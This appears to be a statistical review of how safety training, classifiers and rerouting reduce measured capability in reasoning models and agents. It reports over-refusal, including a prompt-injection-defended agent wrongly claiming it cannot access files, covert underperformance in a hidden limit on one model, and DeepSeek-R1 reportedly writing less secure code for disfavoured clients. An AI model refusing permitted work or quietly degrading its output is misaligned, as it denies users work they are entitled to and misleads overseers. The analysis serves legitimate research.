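DirectRefusal lowered the model's scores by more than reasoning training had raised them, leaving it below the original Qwen model on every test. Mathematics looks worst hit in percentage points, since MATH500 fell by 43 and AIME24 by 27, while GPQA, the science test, fell by 23. But guessing scores 25% on GPQA, and science looks worst hit after correcting for chance. The model kept only 31% of its margin above guessing on GPQA, compared with 33% of its score on AIME24 and 53% on MATH500.

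SafeChain training lowered scores on AIME24 by 10 points, GPQA by 7 and MATH500 by 4. In log-odds, with GPQA corrected for guessing, these losses are 0.44, 0.39 and 0.45 logits. A single drop in ability of about 0.4 logits would explain all three. The close agreement is partly luck, because the AIME24 figure comes from solving 9 problems instead of 12.

The four versions in the table also rank in the same order on all three tests, so a state-trace plot would show no sign of a second cause. Four versions are too few for a strong test, but these results provide no evidence that safety training selectively degraded mathematics or science.

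The other two models, which the researchers tested only on GPQA, cast doubt on the idea that models lose accuracy in exchange for safety. SafeChain training lowered LIMO's score from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The third model, which DeepSeek had trained on its own R1 model's reasoning, lost only 1 point. The researchers suspected that this was because the SafeChain examples also came from a DeepSeek model, and training on familiar text does less damage.

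### Rewriting the safety examples

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tests that suspicion. Before training a model, the researchers asked it to restate the reasoning and answer of each safety example in its own words. They kept the original when the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. They tried this on DirectRefusal and two other sets of about 1,000 examples. STAR-1 contains reasoning that applies written safety policies, and R1-ACT puts its reasoning into a fixed three-step structure.

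| Model and training | GPQA | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, before | 39.9% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 25.8% | 10.2% | 26.6% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9% | 65.6% | 71.1% |
| STAR-1 | 31.3% | 54.3% | 66.3% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8% | 64.4% | 69.7% |
| R1-ACT | 24.7% | 20.0% | 35.2% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| s1.1-32B, before | 60.1% | 92.6% | 94.1% |
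| DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 74.4% | 58.1% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 47.0% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

With DirectRefusal, the smaller model lost 71 points on MATH500, 54 on GSM8K and 14 on GPQA, the science benchmark. The smaller loss on GPQA is weak evidence that science held up better, because the score fell to the guessing level and could hardly have fallen further.

MATH500 and GSM8K make a fairer pair, because both require written answers to mathematics problems and the smaller model started at 81% on both. After all six kinds of training, that model scored lower on MATH500, the harder set, than on GSM8K, by as much as 16 points. In the larger model, however, the GSM8K score fell by 36 points and the MATH500 score by only 18. The training therefore doesn't damage all mathematics equally, or consistently do more damage on harder problems.

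The larger model also provides a check on *Safety Tax*, which trained the same model on the same examples. Both studies found about 35% on GPQA after training, but on MATH500 one found 74.4% and the other 48.8%. Different token limits or scoring may explain this 26-point gap, but it is as large as most of the differences between domains that either study reports.

Rewriting helped in every comparison in the table and usually reduced safety only slightly. With DirectRefusal, the smaller model's average safety score on three tests was 96.3% with rewriting and 99.5% without. These results are good evidence that the wording of the examples matters, but weaker evidence about why.

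The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to drift from the model's own way of writing. As they trained on more unrewritten examples, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% and the model's answers became less similar to its earlier ones. When they fixed the total at 600 examples and increased the rewritten share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. However, they measured similarity on answers to MATH500 problems. A model that has begun to fail those problems will write different text whatever caused the failure, so some of the correlation between similarity and accuracy would appear even if drift were not the cause.

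Shorter reasoning could also explain the loss of accuracy. Rewriting the safety examples raised average reasoning accuracy by 30 points with DirectRefusal, where every example contains only a six-word thought, but by only 3 points with STAR-1, whose examples already contain real deliberation. Asking a reasoning model to restate a six-word thought probably makes the thought longer as well as more familiar. Rewrites that match the originals in length would separate the effect of length from that of familiarity. The paper also mentions a study that found a better balance between safety and reasoning with shorter safety examples, so length alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

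Part of the loss may be refusal. The researchers attribute the low word overlap between old and new answers to the retrained model repeating set phrases from the safety examples. If it did so on MATH500, it was declining problems it might still have been able to solve. Their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options, also suggest refusal. After R1-ACT training, the smaller model scored 4.3%, well below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so it must often have given no usable answer.

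### Gradient conflict

A third explanation concerns the training updates themselves. Each step moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the safety loss, which is opposite to its gradient *g*ₛ. If another task has the gradient *g*ᵣ, a small step of size η changes that task's loss by about

$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle.$$

When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and a step toward safety worsens performance on the other task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) summarizes a paper by Robin Young that describes this geometrically, with the tax as the projection of the safety direction onto the space of directions that support capabilities. If the safety direction does not overlap with that space, safety training does not reduce capabilities, at least for small changes.

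Shortened reasoning is a cause shared across tasks, and it should hurt each task in proportion to the number of steps the task needs. Gradient conflict can be selective, because each skill has its own gradient and some may oppose the safety update more than others.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues based their remedy on this account. To find the directions to protect, they computed gradients on 100 to 200 general examples for each skill and turned these gradients into a set of perpendicular unit directions, the columns of a matrix *U*. Each safety update then becomes

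$$\tilde g_s = g_s - U U^{\top} g_s.$$

Their main comparison includes science and general knowledge but neither mathematics nor code. For Qwen2.5-7B, SFT followed by DPO lowered GPQA from 34.2% to 31.0%, MMLU from 73.5% to 72.1%, and IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit formatting instructions, from 64.3% to 51.9%. With the projection, IFEval stayed at 64.0%, but GPQA was 31.3% and MMLU fell further to 70.6%. The method therefore protected instruction-following but not performance on the two multiple-choice tests, where training had caused little loss.

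The choice of protected directions also mattered. In a DPO experiment, protecting only a truthfulness direction raised the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, from 1.6% to 3.2%, while protecting only a helpfulness direction raised it to 1.9%. This is consistent with skills having partly separate gradients, though all the scores are very low.

### Code

The best data on code come from Sun, Liu and colleagues, who compared seven ways of making DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models safer. Their own method, SAVeR², uses reinforcement learning in which another language model grades whether the reasoning identifies harmful intent, stays harmless and agrees with the answer, and whether the answer is useful. The model trains on mathematics and code at the same time, with checked answers and executed programs as rewards. When the safety gradient conflicts with the gradient from these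 tasks, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

The next table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over all seven methods. LiveCodeBench and HumanEval both test programming, and HumanEval is much easier.

| Model size | AIME24 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | −3.8 | −1.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
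| 7 billion | −3.3 | −1.6 | −6.3 | −2.5 |
| 14 billion | −1.4 | −2.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 |

In the middle row, safety training appears to damage code in particular, partly because of where the 7-billion model started. It scored near 40% on LiveCodeBench and near 93% on MATH500, and a given change in log-odds moves a score more at 40% than at 93%. In log-odds, its average losses were 0.27 and 0.25 on the two code tests and 0.22 and 0.14 on MATH500 and AIME24. The 14-billion model's largest loss on that scale was on MATH500, and the smallest model's code scores rose slightly. All seven methods also share one "before" score at each size, so a lucky starting run would make every method look harmful.

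SAVeR² left the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on AIME24, MATH500 and HumanEval about the same or slightly higher. The model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, or 10 fewer problems out of 166. Chance could produce a difference of that size, but the result does not support the paper's description of the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". There is also little sign that gradient conflict was the main cause of the loss, since the model solved only two fewer problems without the projection, scoring 32.5%. Leaving out the mathematics and code data lowered the score to 30.1%.

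The choice of safety examples can greatly affect how much coding ability a model loses. In the paper that introduced SafeChain, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 39.3% on LiveCodeBench before training on SafeChain's examples and 39.6% afterwards. Training on a standard safety dataset instead reduced the score to 14.5%.

Several of the successful remedies keep the model close to its original state. The rewriting study also tested QLoRA, which freezes a compressed copy of the model and trains a small set of added weights. Using QLoRA with rewritten examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 38.3% to 98.7% and its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 59.2%. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model without gradients. At each step, they made 30 randomly altered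 copies of the model, moved its weights toward the copies that behaved more safely, and pulled the weights back toward their original values. The model became safer and largely kept its accuracy in mathematics.

### One small model trained eight times

Most of these studies report one training run per method, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B in eight separate runs and defined in advance what would count as a loss of capability. The training combined DPO with a term that keeps the preferred answers likely, and it changed only 0.034% of the parameters.

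The training data were 647 pairs of answers about company filings. In 447 pairs, the preferred answer was a detailed analysis of around 200 words and the rejected one was a shorter version without its figures and dates. In the other 200, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool. Training widens a margin between the two kinds of answer:

$$m = \beta\,\big[r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big].$$

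Here *r* is the change in an answer's average log-probability per token since training began, and β was 0.5. Over 96% of the growth in the margin came from making rejected answers less likely. At a margin of 7, close to the final value, the typical token in a rejected answer had become about a million times less probable.

Yuan tested three structured tasks with 160 items each and used an equivalence test to check whether each change was within 5 points of zero.

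| Task | Required output | Before | After | Change | 90% interval over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company, section and date in JSON | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 |
| JSON | A tool call with its inputs | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 |
| Routing | One of five labels | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 |

Extraction passed. JSON narrowly failed because a second interval, which accounted for the choice of test items, reached −5.31. Routing failed in all eight runs, but the losses ranged from 17 to 45 points, so a single run could have suggested either a moderate problem or a severe one.

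The JSON loss looks small partly because the model started near a perfect score. Its JSON errors rose from 2 in 160 items to an average of between 7 and 8. In log-odds, the losses are about 0.2 for extraction, 1.4 for JSON and 2.2 for routing, so routing still suffered most, but the JSON loss was closer to routing's than to extraction's.

Yuan calls the losses "task-selective". A common cause could also produce unequal losses, but two results suggest that more is involved. At the checkpoint where the margin first passed 1, extraction had improved by 2 points on average, with no run below its starting score, while routing had already lost 12 points. A decline in a single shared ability cannot explain both changes. The second result concerns answer format. Wang and Bagci found that random damage usually harms JSON answers sooner than bare answers, but here both JSON tasks held up better than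 the bare-label task.

The cause remains uncertain. Yuan suggests that training toward long analytical answers interferes most with the task with the shortest output. But when the model broke the routing format, it produced labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", in the right style but outside the permitted five, rather than long answers. These format errors peaked at about 20% of answers midway through training and fell to 11% by the end, while the share of answers with a valid but wrong label kept rising, reaching 26%. Valid but wrong labels account for roughly two-thirds of the final performance loss.

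Familiar content may also have helped preserve performance on the extraction task. At least 81 of its 160 items involved a company and section that also appeared in the preference data, whereas the routing task had no such overlap. Three tasks are too few to separate this effect from that of format.

The model's probabilities help explain why similar internal changes can affect scores very differently. The log-probability of the correct answer fell by 1.04 per token on JSON and by 1.47 on routing, only 1.4 times as much, but routing lost almost nine times as many points. On JSON, the correct answer usually remained the model's most probable output.

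### A collapse that the scorer invented

Extraction also seemed to collapse midway through training, but only because the scorer required an exact match. The model had begun to write "1" where the reference answer had "Item 1", or the reverse, and its average score was 61.6% when the margin reached 3. After Yuan normalized the section names so that both forms counted as correct, the average was 98.8%, slightly above the score before training. In one run, 69 of the 72 apparent errors were correct answers in a different form.

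By the end of training, the habit affected only 9% of answers. A tester using the strict scorer would therefore have reported a severe loss of capability followed by a recovery, even though accuracy had barely changed. As with GPT-4's code in 2023, the strict score measures whether the output is in the format a particular program expects, and only the normalized score measures whether the model found the right section.

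Yuan noticed the problem in a pilot and set the new scoring rule before the main experiment. Two of the eight runs repeat pilot runs, but the verdicts are the same with only the other six. The plan's dates come from Yuan's own records, since the repository became public only in October 2026.

These results come from one small model trained on artificial preference pairs that were easy to tell apart, with no safety data. There was also no comparison run without the term that protects preferred answers. The results show that preference training can leave one structured task intact while ruining another, but they don't measure how much safety training degrades performance.

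### From small models to frontier models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The exception is SAVeR², which Sun, Liu and colleagues also applied to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The model's MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, while the share of responses with safe reasoning rose from 38% to 73%. They report no mathematics or code scores at this size.

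They list MMLU scores for two closed models beside it, 84.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 85.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These scores are for finished products, so they don't show whether safety training reduced capability. Only the developer of a closed model can measure that, because only the developer has the version from before safety training. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF, but the comparison covered RLHF as a whole, and GPT-4 had no reasoning training whose effects could be lost.

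Developers also train their models differently from the experiments with the largest losses, which trained a finished reasoning model on safety examples alone. DeepSeek's account of R1, quoted in *Safety Tax*, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while still improving its reasoning. The SAVeR² results depended heavily on including mathematics and code in the training, so a 43-point fall on MATH500 is better evidence about safety-only training than about what a leading laboratory's model has lost. High scores in a released model do not prove that safety training did little harm either, because extra training in mathematics or code can make up for the loss.

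## Refusals, filters and rerouted requests

Most benchmarks score a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model that starts refusing more biology questions therefore looks as if it has become less capable in biology. The refusals can come from safety training, which changes the model, or from a filter that the provider puts in front of an unchanged model. Some filters send the request to a weaker model instead of blocking it, and the weaker model's answer then counts toward the stronger model's score.

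### Separating refusals from mistakes

Let *r* be the share of questions that a model answers and *q* the share of those answers that are right. If refusals score zero, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{answered}}{\text{all}} \times \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{answered}} = r\,q.$$

Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a biology test and gets 80 right. After safety training it refuses 25 of them, more or less at random, and gets 60 of the other 75 right. Its accuracy when it answers is still 80%, so the drop in its score from 80% to 60% (0.75 × 0.80) comes entirely from the lower answer rate.

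Random refusals also lower every score by the same proportion, whereas a loss of ability lowers scores most, in percentage points, near the middle of the scale. If a model refuses a quarter of the questions, a score of 95% becomes 71% and a score of 20% becomes 15%. These are losses of about 2.0 and 0.35 logits, so a tester who mistook the refusals for lost ability would conclude that the model had lost far more ability on the easy test than on the hard one.

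In practice, models seldom refuse at random, and this biases *q* as well. Suppose the biology model could still answer the same 80 questions correctly but refuses 25. If those 25 include all 20 that it would have got wrong, it gets 75 out of 75 on the rest. If it would have got all 25 refused questions right, it gets 55 out of 75, or 73%. Accuracy among answered questions can therefore range from 73% to 100% with no change in ability.

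A tester usually has the opposite problem: *r* and *q* are known, and the unknown is *A*, the accuracy the model would reach if it answered everything. The refused questions could all have been right or all wrong, so

$$r\,q \;\le\; A \;\le\; r\,q + (1-r).$$

For the biology model the limits are 60% and 85%, so its ability could have fallen by as much as 20 points or risen by as much as 5. The gap between the limits always equals the refusal rate. If the test has four options per question and the model would do at least as well as guessing on the questions it refused, the lower limit rises to 66%.

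Comparing two versions only on questions that both answered removes the bias for those questions. It gives no information about the rest.

### Agents trained to resist injected instructions

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files or sending messages. Attackers can plant instructions in the text an agent reads, which is called prompt injection, so developers train models to ignore such instructions. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) measured how this training affects harmless work, using 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark that cover office work, banking, travel and messaging.

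The comparison covered three defences. StruQ fine-tunes a model on prompts that separate instructions from data, SecAlign uses DPO to make safe responses more likely, and Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of SecAlign.

| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Finished before the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
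| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The agent's first action is the cleanest evidence, because the agent has seen only its instructions and the task. Later steps were not entirely ordinary, since Li and Zhao added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the later tool outputs. SecAlign's failures at the first step were all refusals. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, a SecAlign model replied that it could not access files, although its prompt listed the tools for doing so. StruQ's failures were mostly malformed commands. SecAlign's failures therefore mainly reflect a lower answer rate, while StruQ's are closer to the formatting problems that made GPT-4's code fail in 2023.

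The last column counts a task as finished if the agent declares it finished, even with a wrong result. With StruQ, Llama-3 failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but still finished 80%, so either it usually recovered on a later attempt or it often stopped with a wrong answer. Recovery would fit poorly with Li and Zhao's account, in which a defended model repeats the same failure until it runs out of steps.

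They conclude more broadly that defence training systematically destroys an agent's competence. Meta SecAlign is a counterexample in their own data, since its task completion rate was only 1 point lower than the undefended model's. The comparison is imperfect because the undefended model was Llama-3-8B, not the newer Llama-3.1-8B, but defence training clearly doesn't have to cause a large loss of competence.

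Li and Zhao also tested 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". About half had nothing to do with security, like a note on ignoring spaces when comparing two files. The rest were about security, like advice on bypassing a certificate check while developing software. The table shows how often each model wrongly refused.

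| Defence and model | General documents | Security documents |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3 | 70.0% (21 of 30) | 71.0% (22 of 31) |
| SecAlign, Llama-3 | 3.3% (1 of 30) | 45.2% (14 of 31) |
| SecAlign, Mistral | 6.7% (2 of 30) | 64.5% (20 of 31) |

StruQ made Llama-3 refuse trigger words wherever they appeared, while SecAlign made both models refuse them mainly near other security terms. The two defences have the same aim, but StruQ's side effect was uniform when measured in percentage points, and SecAlign's was selective. Testing SecAlign only on general documents would have revealed almost no over-refusal.

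These refusal rates are poor estimates of the rates on ordinary documentation, because Li and Zhao chose samples to expose cases where an undefended model complies and a defended one refuses. That choice nearly guarantees a rate close to zero for the undefended models. The difference between contexts is more informative, though the samples are few. For SecAlign on Llama-3, the difference is 42 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 23 to 60. For StruQ, it is 1 point, but the interval runs from −22 to +24, so the evidence that StruQ's side effect is uniform is much weaker than the evidence that SecAlign's varies with context.

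The contrast also does not prove that the two defences trained different tendencies into the model. Llama-3 refused no documents of either kind without a defence. It refused 45% of security documents and 3% of the others with SecAlign, and 71% and 70% with StruQ. Both rates rise from no defence to SecAlign to StruQ, so a state-trace plot would not rule out a single tendency to react to trigger words that is weaker under SecAlign and affects security documents more.

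### Over-refusal and how to count it

Further training can also reduce over-refusal, even when the training is unrelated to safety. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on school arithmetic. The model's arithmetic score rose from 58.2% to 68.4%, while its refusal rate fell from 19.8% to 7.3% on harmless prompts and from 95.5% to 81.0% on harmful ones.

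D-prime and the criterion can also separate sensitivity from bias in refusals, with refusals of harmful prompts counted as hits and refusals of harmless ones as false alarms. D-prime fell only from 2.54 to 2.33. The criterion moved from −0.42, a lean toward refusing, to +0.29, a lean toward answering, so most of the change was a greater readiness to answer both harmful and harmless prompts.

Heimann and Jacob then retrained the model, giving more weight to the final answer to each problem and less to the working. They measured discrimination as the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. This difference was 75.7 points for the original model, 73.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 77.9 with the strongest reweighting. They conclude that reweighting improves discrimination itself and doesn't just make the model more reluctant to answer. The d-prime results support this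 less strongly. D-prime was 2.34 when working and answer had equal weight, almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, and 2.45 with the strongest reweighting, still below the original model. The conclusion therefore depends on the scale, as it does for the mathematics and code scores.

All such figures depend on a rule for recognizing a refusal. The simplest rule searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot assist". It misses refusals that are worded differently and replies that quietly change the subject. How many it misses depends on the model's style. If two models each refuse 20% of requests, but one uses a listed phrase in 95% of its refusals and the other in 60%, their measured refusal rates will be 19% and 12%. Retraining that changes only the wording of refusals would look like a change in how often the model refuses.

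Even when a model clearly refuses, the reason may not be clear. A model may decline to give a phone number because the person is fictional or because the number is private. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of closely matched prompts to separate these cases and found that the two kinds of refusal share much of their internal signal. They also found that training models to refuse unsafe requests first and unanswerable ones second substantially reduced general capability, while the reverse order preserved it.

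Many researchers now use a second model to judge replies, but these judges measure different things. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) put 1,840 unsafe questions to fine-tuned models. One judge scored whether each reply complied, and another, Llama Guard, scored whether it was harmful. The two scores did not track each other. One reason may be that a reply can engage with a dangerous question, for example by explaining the risks, without giving any usable help.

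Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes answered the safety questions with a single letter or word. Llama Guard also failed here, labelling many of these meaningless replies unsafe. This made lost ability look like lost caution, the reverse of the usual confusion, in which a refusal is scored as a mistake and caution looks like lost ability.

### Claude Fable 5 and selectivity by design

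In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected partners, and Claude Fable 5, with the same weights, went to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. Anthropic said at launch that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead when the classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model. The company said this affected under 5% of sessions, but these included most biology and chemistry requests. It acknowledged that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests and said it had accepted overly broad filters to release the model sooner.

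Rerouting requests selectively degrades the service without reducing the model's capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. When they trigger, Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus automatically and notify the user, while the API blocks the request unless the developer has turned on the fallback.

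A benchmark run with the fallback measures a mixture,

$$B = r\,q_F + (1-r)\,q_O,$$

where *q*ꜰ is Fable's accuracy on the questions it answers and *q*ₒ is Opus's accuracy on the rest. Counting rerouted questions as failures leaves only the first term. The testing company Vals AI ran its benchmarks with the fallback on, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) names GPQA among the tests it affected most. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Its rank fell from 2nd to 94th.

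These two scores put bounds on Fable's refusal rate. Opus contributed the 37.6-point difference between them, so Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It cannot have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered 55.6% correctly. Its accuracy when answering was therefore between 89% and 100%. The drop is not evidence that Fable is weak at science. Opus supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers in the 93% score, so that score does not measure Fable alone.

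The share of rerouted requests varies widely with the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index of ten benchmarks, mostly science questions. For the successor released in September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores both with fallback and with fallback-assisted tasks counted as failures. Readers can use these scores to work out how wide the limits are on what Fable 5.1 would score if it did every task alone.

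| Benchmark | Tasks using fallback | Score with fallback | Fallback counted as failure | Limits for Fable 5.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% to 87.6% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%, while only 16% of the fallback-assisted tasks succeeded. The classifiers decided which tasks went to the fallback models, and tasks that resemble security work may be harder, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much the models differ in ability. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, handled this better with the original Fable 5 by comparing models on the tasks Fable 5 had completed without fallback. Of those tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 23.8% and Opus 4.8 15.8%.

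Sometimes too few answers remain for any comparison. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one of its benchmarks. Refusals depended heavily on the topic. Work on pathogens nearly always triggered one, as did some interpretation of human genomes, such as how variants affect a patient's response to a drug, while tasks on zebrafish and mice never did. Refusals also depended on the harness, and the rate on one benchmark was 49.3% in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically about 1,900 tokens in, so a search of the opening lines for stock refusal phrases would miss them.

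Anthropic can also change the filters at any time. It suspended access to Fable 5 after the launch and later re-released it with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic said the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* found that the score on its software engineering benchmark had fallen by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss was in diagnosing faults from system records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score for connecting software systems fell by 2 points, and the score on a separate benchmark of professional-services work barely changed.

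Mercor attributes the loss to the classifier, and the results are consistent with that. But Opus 4.8 scores 45.3% on the whole benchmark. If it did about that well on the rerouted tasks, roughly half of all tasks must have been rerouted to explain the loss, which would mean nearly every diagnosis task. Mercor doesn't report how many tasks were rerouted, so readers can't check this. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to let more harmless uses through.

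Under one of Fable 5's original limits, when a request concerned the development of frontier language models, Anthropic made the model less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated in the first version of the system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, someone who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had a 74% chance of never triggering the limit, so an outsider would have struggled to find it by general testing. Within days Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

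## DeepSeek-R1's code when prompts mention politically sensitive groups

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the prompt placed the client in Tibet, even though the programming task stayed the same. The reported loss of quality depended on the client, whereas Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 depended on the subject of the request. Keeping the task the same avoids the main weakness of comparisons between domains, but CrowdStrike published too few figures to show how large the effect is or whether politics causes it.

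### The same tasks for 121 clients

CrowdStrike researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The system prompt told the model to generate code and then described the client, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The list of descriptions contains 13 named organizations, 11 general contexts and eight places, groups or disputes. If the researchers used each named organization alone and paired every general context (or none) with every place, group or dispute (or none), there were 13 + 12 × 9 = 121 descriptions, which matches CrowdStrike's total.

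The researchers sent each combination of task and description five times, for 121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 responses per model. They ran R1's published weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results. A second language model judged the security of each answer on a scale from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person also rated, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

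Holding the tasks fixed removes the confound that makes losses in mathematics and code so hard to compare. Suppose description *c* lowers the model's effective ability by δ. In the formula for common-cause loss, the log-odds of secure code on task *t* then fall by *a*δ, and the falls under two descriptions differ by

$$a_t\,\delta_c - a_t\,\delta_{c'} = a_t(\delta_c - \delta_{c'}).$$

The task is the same on both sides of the comparison, so its discriminating power *a* is too. A harder or more sensitive test therefore cannot explain why one client appears to get worse code than another. The weights are also the same throughout, so any difference is in the model's behaviour. If the model writes secure code when the prompt omits Tibet, it still has the ability to write it when the prompt mentions Tibet.

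### The published rates

CrowdStrike gives two vulnerability rates for R1. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes two more from an earlier Washington Post report on the same research.

| Client described in the prompt | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| Industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% |

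R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, and 61% of those for the Islamic State. Western models almost always wrote the code for Falun Gong. In many of its refusals, R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then declined in a one-line final answer. Since no outside filter was running, this behavior must come from the weights.

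CrowdStrike illustrates the effect with a PayPal task. R1 wrote a secure program when the prompt described no client, and an invalid program with hard-coded secrets when the client was a financial institution in Tibet. A single pair like this is weak evidence. If R1 wrote insecure code for this task at the overall rates of 19% without Tibet and 27.2% with it, only the Tibet program would be insecure in 22% of pairs, and only the other program in 14%.

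In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. It repeatedly built working sites with severe flaws, and 35% of them stored passwords with weak protection or none. When R1 was asked for a football fan club's site, its code had milder flaws, but CrowdStrike gives no rate for that request.

The 19% baseline is useful only for comparisons within this experiment. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports that the testing company Veracode found flaws in 38% of code from 18 models in October 2026. Even the two best, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, failed 27% of its tests. Those models are much newer than R1, so their higher failure rate probably reflects harder tasks or stricter scoring.

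### How strong is the Tibet result?

Each description has 50 × 5 = 250 responses, and 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68. If the baseline also rests on 250 responses, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.272\times0.728}{250}+\frac{0.19\times0.81}{250}} \approx 0.0375.$$

The difference of 8.2 percentage points is then about 2.2 standard errors (*z* ≈ 2.2), with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 16 points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. That would be modest evidence if Tibet and industrial control had been the only comparison. With 120 descriptions compared against the baseline, about six should pass the usual 5% threshold even if none has an effect. The simplest correction for that many comparisons requires a *z* of about 3.5.

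CrowdStrike may have calculated its baseline from many neutral prompts instead of one. Even if the 19% baseline had no sampling error, *z* would rise only to between 2.9 and 3.3, depending on the standard error formula, and would still be below 3.5.

A baseline with no client also cannot isolate the effect of Tibet, because the prompt added an industrial control system as well. Code for such systems was already vulnerable 22.8% of the time when the prompt named no group. If the two rates come from the same runs, adding Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 points, with a *z* of 1.1 and an interval from −3 to +12. The industrial control system would then account for nearly half of the reported increase.

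These calculations treat the responses as independent, but five answers to one task resemble each other. The tasks are also the same under both descriptions, so an analyst can compare each task with itself. Let *s* be the standard deviation of Tibet's effect across tasks, and let ρ be the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from some tasks being riskier than others. With *v* = *p*(1 − *p*) for each of the two rates, the paired standard error satisfies

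$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{50}\left[s^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)(v_0+v_1)}{5}\right].$$

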